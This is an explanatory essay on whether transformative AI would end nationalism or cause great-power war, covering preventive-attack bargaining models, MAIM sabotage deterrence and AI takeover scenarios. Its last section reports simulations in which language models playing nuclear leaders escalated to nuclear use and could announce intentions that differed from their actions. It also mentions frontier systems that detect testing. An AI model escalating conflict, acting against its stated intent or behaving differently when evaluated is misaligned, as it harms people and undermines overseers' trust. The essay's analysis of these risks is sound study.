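# Would transformative AI lead to the end of nationalism or to a global war?

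## What do “the end of nationalism” and “global war” mean here?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the economy and society would match or exceed those of the Industrial Revolution. If it comes, it will arrive in a world of states that answer to no higher government, several of which have nuclear weapons. Writers on the subject often reduce the possible outcomes to two: the great powers fight over the technology, or they give up much of their independence to manage it together.

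Robert Wright, an American journalist whose book *The God Test* appeared in June 2026, describes the choice in nearly those terms. *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as saying that people must “get together as a cohesive global community” if they want good things from AI and not overwhelmingly bad ones. Wright calls the idea of an existential AI race with China a “suicidal ideology”. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in Current Affairs, goes further and blames nationalism itself. It criticizes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who proposed in an essay that the democracies form an “entente” and develop powerful AI before the autocracies do. Amodei argues that an autocracy in the lead might build a worldwide dictatorship. The article replies that dividing into two armed blocs led Europe into the First World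 War, and that the United Nations and international law offer a safer approach.

A reviewer of Wright's book in The New Republic shares the wish for global governance but doubts that fear will bring it about. The reviewer argues that people have lived under the threat of nuclear war for more than 80 years without becoming wiser or more cooperative. That is too sweeping, since the nuclear powers signed treaties that limit their arsenals. Still, no state merged into a larger one because it feared nuclear war. States stayed sovereign and lived with the danger, an outcome that is neither the end of nationalism nor global war.

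### The technology

“Transformative” describes AI's effect on society, while “artificial general intelligence” (AGI) and “superintelligence” describe what AI can do. AGI does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence far exceeds any human in nearly all cognitive work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the bar for AGI somewhat higher, at the level of the most competent humans. It also explains how AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence through an “intelligence explosion”, in which AI systems that do AI research build better successors, which build better ones in turn. But AGI need not transform an economy at once. Sceptics cited in the paper point out that even the most brilliant idea must first go through procurement and production.

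In October 2026 the most advanced systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can often tell when someone is testing them, and AI coding agents do a crucial part of AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues report. Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a roughly 50% chance of superintelligence, which is harder to achieve than AGI, by the end of 2031. The essay gives one person's guess and the survey is three years old, so neither date deserves much weight by itself.

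### States, nations and national loyalty

Sovereignty is a state's final authority over its territory and its independence from any higher authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* treats these as the internal and external sides of the same thing, and stresses that a sovereign has a right to command, not merely the force to make people obey. This distinction matters for AI because a company or a machine could gain great power over a country without anyone granting it a right to rule. Sovereignty can also cover some matters and not others. Many members of the European Union, for example, decide on their own defence but share control of their currencies and trade policy with the Union.

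A nation is a people, and its borders may not match those of any state. The French scholar Ernest Renan, whose 1882 lecture the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nationalism* takes as a starting point, thought that a nation needs shared memories and a present will to live together. Others add language, religion or descent. Nationalism is the belief that a nation should have its own state and that its members owe the nation their chief political loyalty. The demand for a state comes from the theorist Ernest Gellner, whose principle Seymour (2022), in *Nationalism*, summarizes as the view that the borders of nation and state should always coincide. Many philosophers demand less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that each nation govern itself in some suitable form, perhaps inside a federation of several nations. A world federation would therefore defeat nationalism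 as Gellner defined it, but nationalism in the looser sense could easily survive inside the federation.

Two phrases from recent policy debates can cause confusion. *The Age of AI Nationalism and Its Effects* (2024) uses “AI nationalism” to mean policies that hamper the production or trade of foreign AI, whether or not officials intend that effect. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines “AI sovereignty” as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. Governments that pursue “sovereign AI” want their own models, chips, data and computing centres. Both phrases concern industry and trade. A government could ban foreign models without its citizens feeling more attached to the nation, and fervent nationalists could still use foreign AI.

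### Four meanings of “the end of nationalism”

People who predict the end of nationalism may have any of four changes in mind, and each could happen without the others.

People's loyalty may move from the nation to humanity as a whole, a faith, a city, or a network with no territory. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama imagined a mild version in 1992, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. National identity would retreat into culture and private life, with the French still enjoying their wines and the Germans their sausages. Governments could keep every legal power they have today. Nationalism has remained a resilient political force since then, so Fukuyama's picture is still a hope.

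States may instead hand authority to a common body. The members of the European Union have already done a good deal of this. World government is the extreme case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes as the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority. A transfer that covered only AI would be far smaller. In one story from *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, the nuclear-armed states put all frontier AI development into a single complex of data centres and inspect one another so that none can secretly build a rival. Each state would lose an important freedom, but would still tax its citizens, police them and teach their children the national history.

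One state might subordinate all the rest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that a country or company at the technological frontier could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance. Only one country would then remain sovereign, but nationalism could survive in all of them. Citizens of the dominant state might take more pride in it than ever, and its leaders could govern the world in the nation's name. The subordinated peoples might also keep their national identities. European empires denied their colonies independence for generations, yet many of those colonies became states. An empire with superintelligent surveillance would be much harder to leave, though, so the colonial precedent may not apply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world order with a single highest decision-making authority. The term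 covers both such an empire and a democratic world government, so it doesn't specify which nation, if any, dominates.

States may also keep their form but lose their power. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI brings a kind of power that neither law nor the state has authorised, and that it may bypass the state except as a customer. Its example is Palantir, an American software company whose chief technology officer said in 2021 that it wanted to be the “central operating system” of the American government. A company's ambition is weak evidence of a state's decline, and a government that can still cancel the contract remains in charge. The greater worry is a government that no longer can. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a handful of firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. People there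 might be as patriotic as before and still vote, but the government they elected could do very little.

### Global war, and why nobody can forbid it

A global war is one that great powers fight directly against each other in more than one region. A great power is a state strong enough to affect the security of countries far beyond its own neighbourhood; the two at the front of AI development are the United States and China. Both world wars meet this definition, but the Cold War does not, because the American and Soviet sides fought mainly through allies and clients. A Chinese-American war confined to the waters around Taiwan would become a global war only if it spread to other regions. *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) distinguishes a war that a state wages with the help of superintelligence from a war that a superintelligence wages on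 its own behalf. Only the first can count as a global war here, because the second is a case of AI takeover.

States that would prefer peace can still end up fighting, because a government with a violent neighbour has no police to call and no court that can make the neighbour obey. Scholars of international relations call this lack of a higher authority anarchy, though they don't mean disorder. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that anarchy makes it hard even for states content with things as they are to reach goals they all share, because cooperating benefits a state if the others cooperate too but may bring disaster if they do not.

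The security dilemma follows from this. When one state takes steps to make itself safer, it makes others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a government trains a powerful AI system to guard its computer networks. The same system might be able to break into a rival's networks, and the rival can't know which use the government intends. The rival prepares for the worse one by building its own system, which the first government then sees as a threat. This dilemma is harder to escape with AI than it was with missiles, because outsiders can count missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

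Fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers from attacking one another. That fear depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear first strike, which states protect by putting missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others, including nuclear-armed states. A country could have the best AI, the richest economy and the strongest conventional army and still lack this advantage if a rival could destroy its cities in retaliation. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines or enable a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would thwart such attempts. Even if he is right, Rendall and colleagues observe, the worry alone might make governments quick to attack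 in a crisis.

### Six outcomes

The table includes the two familiar outcomes and others that the usual choice between them leaves out. “Joint control” covers everything from a shared AI project to a full world government. The entries on loyalty are the most speculative, since no one has seen any of these worlds except the last.

| Outcome | What happens | State sovereignty | National loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
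| Great-power war | Great powers fight each other directly, over AI or with it | The losers may forfeit it; the winners keep it, if anyone wins | Probably hardens during the war; could go either way afterwards |
| One-state dominance | One state gains a decisive strategic advantage and dictates to the rest | Ends everywhere except in the dominant state | Can flourish in the dominant state and persist elsewhere |
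| Joint control | Several states run or police advanced AI through a common body | Shrinks where AI is concerned; ends only under a full world government | May hardly change |
| Loss of power from within | Governments come to depend on firms or AI systems that they cannot overrule | Stays in law, drains away in practice | May survive, attached to a weak state |
| AI takeover | AI systems outside human control hold the decisive power | Ends for every state | Loses most of its political point, if people survive at all |
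| Continuity | AI changes economies and armies, and states adapt | Stays much as it is | Follows causes other than AI |

Continuity could come about in two ways. Özcan and colleagues describe one in which AI progress stalls for lack of good data, and American and Chinese policymakers conclude that the technology will give neither country a decisive military edge. They expected the stall in 2026, and it did not happen that year, though a later one would have the same effect. The other way does not require a stall: Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Geopolitics*, thought that AI might become a geopolitical actor with motives of its own, but expected humanity to muddle through as it had with earlier technologies.

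The outcomes can also follow one another. A state that races for dominance may lose control of the system it builds, and Rendall and colleagues write that the superintelligence might then itself become the “hierarch”. War could also lead to a world authority. Wright told Lichtenberg that catastrophes lead people to think ambitiously about restructuring the political order, and he hoped that, with AI, this would not take a catastrophe. The historical record is mixed. European states began to limit their own sovereignty after the Second World War. But the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, is traditionally read as having strengthened territorial states against both the Holy Roman Emperor and the Church, though some historians dispute this.

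AI could make states more sovereign and more likely to fight, even before any war began. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a catalogue of ways humanity might die out, includes a path that starts with robots in mines, farms and factories. Automation makes each country more self-sufficient, so trade loses its value as a tool of diplomacy, preparing for war becomes easier, and tension keeps escalating. This path is a conjecture, and the current chip supply counts against it, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan and the leading AI programmes depend heavily on that island for now.

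In the story of the shared data centres, the jointly controlled superintelligence serves the governments of the nuclear-armed states. For countries without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil and Indonesia, this would amount to subordination to several states instead of one.

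## Would a state go to war to stop a rival's AI programme?

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger, even though the rival isn't about to attack. Israel did this in 1981 when it bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. A government that expected a rival's AGI to leave it helpless would have a similar motive, and would want to act before the AGI was in use. But war harms even the winner, so it isn't obvious why the two governments wouldn't make a deal instead.

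### Why a deal might fail

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the standard explanation of why rational states go to war. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so any peaceful split that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war. Fearon argued that rational governments fight only when something prevents them from finding such a split or sticking to it. A government may exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and its rival may not believe it. The prize may be impossible to divide, though Fearon thought this was rarely the real obstacle. Or one side may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain once it is stronger, which is called the commitment problem.

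In 2006, Robert Powell showed that a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information about each other. A rising state can promise to be generous later, but by then it will be strong enough to break the promise, and no court will stop it. If the shift is large, nothing the rising state hands over now makes up for what it will be able to take later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) treats Powell's work on this commitment problem as canonical.

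An example shows how large the shift in power must be. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight now, the winner keeps the prize in both periods. The rising state would win a war with probability p1 now and p2 later. A war would impose a one-time cost of cD on the declining state and cR on the rising state.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect

2(1 − p1) − cD.

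If it waits, the best it can hope for in the first period is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period the rising state could get p2 − cR by fighting, so it will concede at most 1 − p2 + cR. The best possible peace is therefore worth

2 − p2 + cR.

The declining state does better to fight now if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

p2 − 2·p1 > cD + cR.

Now suppose the rising state has a 30% chance of winning today and would have a 95% chance once it had AGI. The left side is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. If the two sides' costs add up to 0.2, the declining state attacks, even if the rising state offers it everything in the first period. If the costs add up to 1, the declining state doesn't attack.

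These figures assume that the leap to 95% is certain. Doubt about AGI makes war less likely in this example. If leaders give the leap only a 20% chance, and otherwise expect the odds to stay at 30%, the expected value of p2 is 0.43. The left side is then negative, so an attack wouldn't be worthwhile even if war had no costs. With costs of 0.2, leaders would have to think the leap about 77% likely before they attacked.

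It protects the peace much less if the lead would last. Suppose the later period matters ten times as much as the present one, because whoever gets AGI first is expected to stay ahead for decades. The condition for war becomes 10·p2 − 11·p1 > cD + cR. With a 20% chance of the leap, the left side is now 1, and a war that costs 0.2 looks worthwhile. Nuclear retaliation would cost far more than 0.2 and might destroy more than the prize is worth. In this example, a low-cost attack on an AI programme therefore looks much more tempting than a war between nuclear powers, as long as its costs stay low.

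AI could also weaken the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, which would remove the obstacle Powell described. No such mechanism exists yet, and governments would need it before the shift in power, when they would have the least experience with the technology.

### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash (2025), two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organization, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They ask what would follow politically if rapid progress towards AGI continued, leaving aside whether it is technically possible. They examine three scenarios in which the pressure to attack might lead to war, and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

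Clark (2025) quotes the framework's four variables in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. They are the expected shift in the balance of power, how well the various ways of preventing that shift would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes a rival making excessive demands once it is stronger, even if it never attacks.

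The speed of the shift depends on how AI spreads. If AGI takes years to spread through factories and armies, a state that is behind has time to catch up and little reason to risk war, but waiting becomes much more dangerous if AI systems improve themselves and transform a military within months. According to the passages Clark quotes, an attack is most likely if leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the changes to be fast and the first mover's lead to last.

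Leaders would also have to believe that the enemy was committed to their destruction, that force could stop its programme, and that the fighting wouldn't escalate into a general war that destroyed them anyway. Then they might go to war, or “roll the iron dice”, as the RAND researchers put it. A leader who doubted any one of these beliefs would have a reason to hold back, which helps to explain the low estimate.

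A later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps a more surprising finding from the working paper: a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The two-period example suggests why. Suppose a state already has AGI and its rival's chance of winning a war is only 5%. If the rival then builds its own AGI and the odds become even, the gap that gives the leader a reason to attack is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. This is larger than the 0.35 in the earlier case, although the rival's odds have risen less. The leader would also know from experience what AGI can do. One counterexample is that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep the monopoly it had on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949.

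Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, are less sure that preventive war is unlikely. They accept that superintelligence is still theoretical and that policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. They also accept that cyberattacks might fail to eliminate a rival's programme, and that bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for an activity that looks harmless. But states that feared a rival's decisive advantage have gone to war before. They compare the choice to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles, and suggest that clear evidence of a rival's intelligence explosion would make such a gamble especially likely.

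The comparison with Cuba also supports the more hopeful view, because President Kennedy chose a blockade over air strikes and the American and Soviet governments settled the crisis with a bargain. The same paper quotes President Trump's claim that “WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!” This suggests that he does not dismiss AI as science fiction, though it does not show that he believes losing would end American independence.

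In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on RAND exercises set on "the day after" AGI, in which participants recommended how the United States government should respond. The scenario, called Two Moonshots, left room for disagreement about what an "AGI" was. Participants' definitions affected how much time they thought the government had, which in turn affected their advice. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. People in an exercise don't bear the consequences of their advice, so the result is weak evidence of how probable an attack is. It does support Burdette and Demelash's view that leaders' expectations are important. The haste is also worrying in itself, because the usual procedures give people a chance to point out that the intelligence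 is wrong.

Experts disagree about whether uncertainty raises or lowers the risk of war. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents opposing views on the pace of the race. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which governments misjudge one another's capabilities and intentions, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. In the two-period example, doubt reduces the motive for war. But real governments don't share a single estimate, and one government wrongly convinced that it is about to lose could start a war. Kreps's proposal also depends on transparency, and a race gives governments strong reasons to keep secrets.

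### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think that states will act against a rival's programme, and want to base a system of deterrence on this. Under the system, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), if any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project. Patell and Guest place this paper and the RAND work at opposite ends of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is.

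Under MAIM, intelligence agencies watch rival laboratories and data centres for dangerous projects, especially for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development with full autonomy. Governments then threaten to disrupt such projects and explain as clearly as they can what would provoke them to act. If a rival goes ahead, they start with limited sabotage, such as a cyberattack on its data centres, and show that they are willing to escalate.

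The upper steps are much more violent. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the original paper as saying that some leaders may consider physical attacks on data centres if milder measures fail, though it calls such attacks "likely unnecessary". In dire circumstances states might turn to broader hostilities or threaten assets unrelated to AI, and the policy could then start a war it was meant to prevent.

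The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the condition in which nuclear rivals all have second-strike capability. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, acknowledge that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disrupt a project before it succeeds. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on China or the United States could provoke nuclear retaliation.

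*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that supporters of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) make two claims that readers often confuse. The first describes how states will behave by default, and the second recommends that governments make this behaviour more stable. The evidence for the first claim could be weak for the United States and China but stronger for Russia. The article suggests that Russia may have more reason to sabotage rivals' AI programmes because it can't otherwise compete in AI.

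Critics have attacked the plan at each step, and Hendrycks and Khoja reply to many of them.

A threat works better if the other side knows what will trigger it, but progress in AI has no obvious threshold. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that even a recursion might be a useless red line, since it could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals had time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds if those projections were wrong. They also argue that red lines needn't be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test exactly how destructive it would have to be. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, but taking down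 a power grid is an obvious act of aggression, whereas companies train AI models every day, so a government might cross a vague line without knowing that its rival had drawn one.

Governments may also be unable to see a rival's AI progress clearly enough. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, all of RAND, warn that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Jason Ross Arnold worries about sudden jumps in capability that surprise governments. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems raise the odds of conflict, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They recommend data centre inspections and other forms of verification, which a state could accept to avoid sabotage.

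Their reply works only if states would attack rival AI projects by default. In that case, rules could make the attacks smaller and more predictable. If Burdette and Demelash are right that such attacks are improbable, declaring sabotage an accepted practice might cause conflicts that would not otherwise have happened. Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become “more accepting” of disruption, and argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war. Mueller observes that striking first against an imminent attack may be legal, while a preventive war usually is not. A government would have to interpret “imminent” very broadly to justify a strike on a laboratory.

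Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so a threat to attack them isn't credible. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would require far less than an attack on that scale. They argue that the data centres used for frontier AI are huge and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. They also say that security at most laboratories is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply chain for the best hardware for months or years. On this account, a state could do serious damage without destroying every site, though Mazarr may still be right that it couldn't destroy the programme.

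Sabotage might still only cause delay. Rehman and his colleagues add that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that halts its project out of fear loses the same thing as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival keeps going. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They hope to avoid the most dangerous projects for some years while states build a more stable arrangement.

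Delay can benefit a state that is falling behind. In the two-period example, suppose that the two states divide each period's prize according to their odds in a war. If sabotage postpones the leap by one period, the declining state gets 0.7 of that period's prize instead of 0.05, a gain of 0.65 that might take only a few skilled hackers. But if the sabotage brings a 5% risk of a war that would leave the declining state worse off by 20, the expected loss is 1 and the operation isn't worth it. Much of the dispute about MAIM is over the size of that risk, and nobody has good data on it. States have carried out many cyberattacks that didn't lead to war, but none of those attacks was an attempt to deny a nuclear power what it believed would be the most important technology in history.

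In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept much of the same premise but use it to argue against racing at all. They contend that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating because, if winning would be decisive, rivals have reason to attack whoever is about to win. Katzke and Futerman's alternative, as Patell and Guest describe it, is to refrain from developing superintelligence. MAIM's supporters also hope for agreements eventually, but think that states will accept inspection only once they can punish cheats. Shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could provide another motive for agreement. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation can arise when the players take these dangers into account.

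### Making an attack less tempting

Governments can try to reduce the danger of a preventive attack without threatening to sabotage anyone. Karl Mueller describes three ways to do this in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A state can protect its AI programme so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed, threaten to punish an attacker, or make peace more attractive to its rivals. He defines preventive attacks broadly, to include missile strikes, hacking, sabotage and assassination, with targets ranging from power stations to AI models and the people who build them.

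Protection can mean air defences, secrecy, stronger buildings or spare capacity. Its main drawback is that a state has to pay up front and leave no serious gaps, since an attacker will look for the weakest point. If an attacker has almost nothing to lose, even a tiny chance of success may be enough to invite an attack. A state trying to protect itself might also launch a preventive attack of its own, to destroy a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them.

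In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the defensive side of this idea into a strategy for the United States. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is inspired by the developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and it does not involve winning the AI race or slowing it down. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack beforehand. If preparation keeps the rising state's later chance of victory in the two-period example to 70% instead of 95%, the gap falls from 0.35 to 0.1, which is too small to justify even a war with losses of 0.2.

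*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes another RAND exercise that supports preparing early. Participants in the Robot Insurgency scenario thought that a successful response would depend on what the government had done before the crisis. They wanted more resilient infrastructure, a detailed response plan, and the ability to analyse AI and cyber incidents quickly. Quick analysis could also help a government that is considering retaliation find out who attacked it.

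Threats of punishment have served nuclear powers well, and they probably discourage a large missile strike on American or Chinese data centres. They are less convincing against a small, deniable attack. A government may not know who was responsible, and few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a damaged cooling system. Retaliating in kind may not frighten the attacker either. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for the opponent's queen in chess, since a state that is losing the AI race might gladly accept damage to its own programme in exchange for damage to its rival's more advanced one.

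The remaining approach is reassurance, the subject of Patell and Guest's paper. They want the United States to show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, which they call "trampling", even if it could. This restraint is meant to serve American interests, since a war with a near-equal would be terrible for the United States even if it won. They note that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than to win a nuclear war.

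Promises alone would give rivals only weak assurance. A president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty and hope that the damage to America's reputation would deter anyone from breaking the vow. But an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had a decisive advantage. The gain might far outweigh the damage to its reputation, and American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, and it is an extreme form of Powell's commitment problem. They add that intentions can change, because officials leave office and those who stay may want more once dominance is within reach.

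They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make trampling difficult or impossible. Their near-term proposals include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave, and using hardware to keep AIs from acquiring certain capabilities. More speculative ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist. A foreign government would have to be able to check any of these measures, which could mean giving it access to some of America's most closely guarded systems.

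Patell and Guest concede that restraint is unlikely to completely reassure an adversary that is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Real adversaries will have doubts about both, so much less reassurance may be enough. In the example with war costs of 0.2, the declining state attacks only if it thinks a harmful leap is at least 77% likely. Suppose it is 90% sure that the United States will make the leap, but comes to believe there is a one-in-five chance that Washington wouldn't exploit it. The probability of a harmful leap falls to 72%, so the state would not attack. If the adversary expects to catch up, the commitment to restraint might not have to be permanent.

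The measures can interfere with one another. MAIM's supporters warn against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, while the RAND researchers recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres. Mueller admits that a state cannot maximize both its protection and the vulnerability that might reassure its rivals. Sharing technology to build trust could also make a rival's attack more effective. Mueller thinks resilience and better ways to identify attackers are among the safer investments, since they give a country little new power to harm others.

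He also advises whichever country is leading not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. That would not take much effort, but the American government has little control over the message. Much of the talk about AGI comes from AI companies, which have a strong incentive to promise investors a revolution.

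## Could AI bring on a war that no government planned?

A government that would never order a preventive attack can still end up at war. It may misjudge a rival's strength, its machines may react faster than its leaders can think, or a smaller country's quarrel may draw it in. Historians still dispute how far any government in 1914 wanted the war that followed. AI could make such wars more likely, though it might also help governments avoid them.

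### Misjudging a rival's strength

Two overconfident governments can fight even when both would prefer a deal. In Fearon's example of a disputed territory worth 100, where war costs each side 10, suppose each government thinks it has a 70% chance of winning. Each expects to gain 60 by fighting, so each demands at least 60, and no division of 100 satisfies both. The true chances add up to 100%, but a deal remains possible until the two governments' estimates add up to more than 120%, so they can be somewhat too optimistic without going to war.

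A government can more easily make a large error about a rival's AI than about its missiles. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) explains that analysts can estimate the capacity of a rival's data centres, but experts dispute whether tests measure what a model can do, and test scores are weak evidence of how it would perform in battle. Two countries' military AI systems may first meet in combat. Rendall and colleagues add that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems.

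This uncertainty leads Sarah Kreps to favour a faster and more open race. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, and compares the wait to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet leaders knew little about each other's forces and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes that developers keep their designs and training data secret but publish test results and let others see roughly how much computing power they use. Governments could then adjust their expectations gradually and would have less reason to imagine the worst.

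The Cuban case only partly supports her. By late 1961 American satellites had shown that the Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles, and the crisis came a year later. Better information had corrected an American error, but it had also exposed a Soviet weakness that Khrushchev wanted to repair.

Miles Brundage sees speed as the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. As evidence of haste, he points out that AI companies used to hold some finished models back for many months, but more recently have reported outside testing that lasted only days or weeks. He concedes that better procedures explain part of the change. He also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

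Much of this disagreement comes from different timelines. If Brundage is right about 2027, there will be no long period of uncertainty to shorten, and little time to build the openness that Kreps wants. Brundage also wants openness, and proposes that governments track computing hardware and audit AI models. The main question is whether companies and states in a hurry would allow it. His evidence about testing suggests they would cut corners, but it concerns commercial products, and armed forces may be more careful with weapons.

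### Less time to decide

A nuclear power that detects incoming missiles has traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check the warning and choose a response. AI Frontiers warns that new weapons could cut this to less than ten minutes. AI-assisted navigation helps boost-glide missiles manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later, even though they fly no faster than ordinary intercontinental missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and then had time to reject them.

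Brundage also worries about a "flash war", similar to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to drive prices down within minutes. One side's automated defences would react to a supposed threat, the other side's would respond, and people would die before any leader understood what was happening. Stock exchanges cancelled some of the worst trades after the crash, but a missile strike can't be reversed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* includes a story in which politicians program red lines into fleets of drones to look tough during negotiations. A small violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses another red line, and leaders who want to stop the fighting fear looking weak.

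These hypothetical scenarios depend on governments letting machines use force without approval. Leaders who keep full authority can also make bad decisions if they rely too much on a machine's advice.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what such advice might look like by having language models play national leaders. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models responded more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Those models are now old, and the studies mostly used single decisions or simple games.

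Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Payne also built in accidents, giving each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of becoming more violent than the model had chosen. The opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

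At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, the crisis reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95% figure for nuclear threats, which are much less serious than nuclear use. Payne's paper reports 95% for both. The table shows the percentage of games in which each model reached each level of escalation.

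| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column includes three cases of all-out war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme nuclear option, and Payne's accident rule turned it into all-out war.

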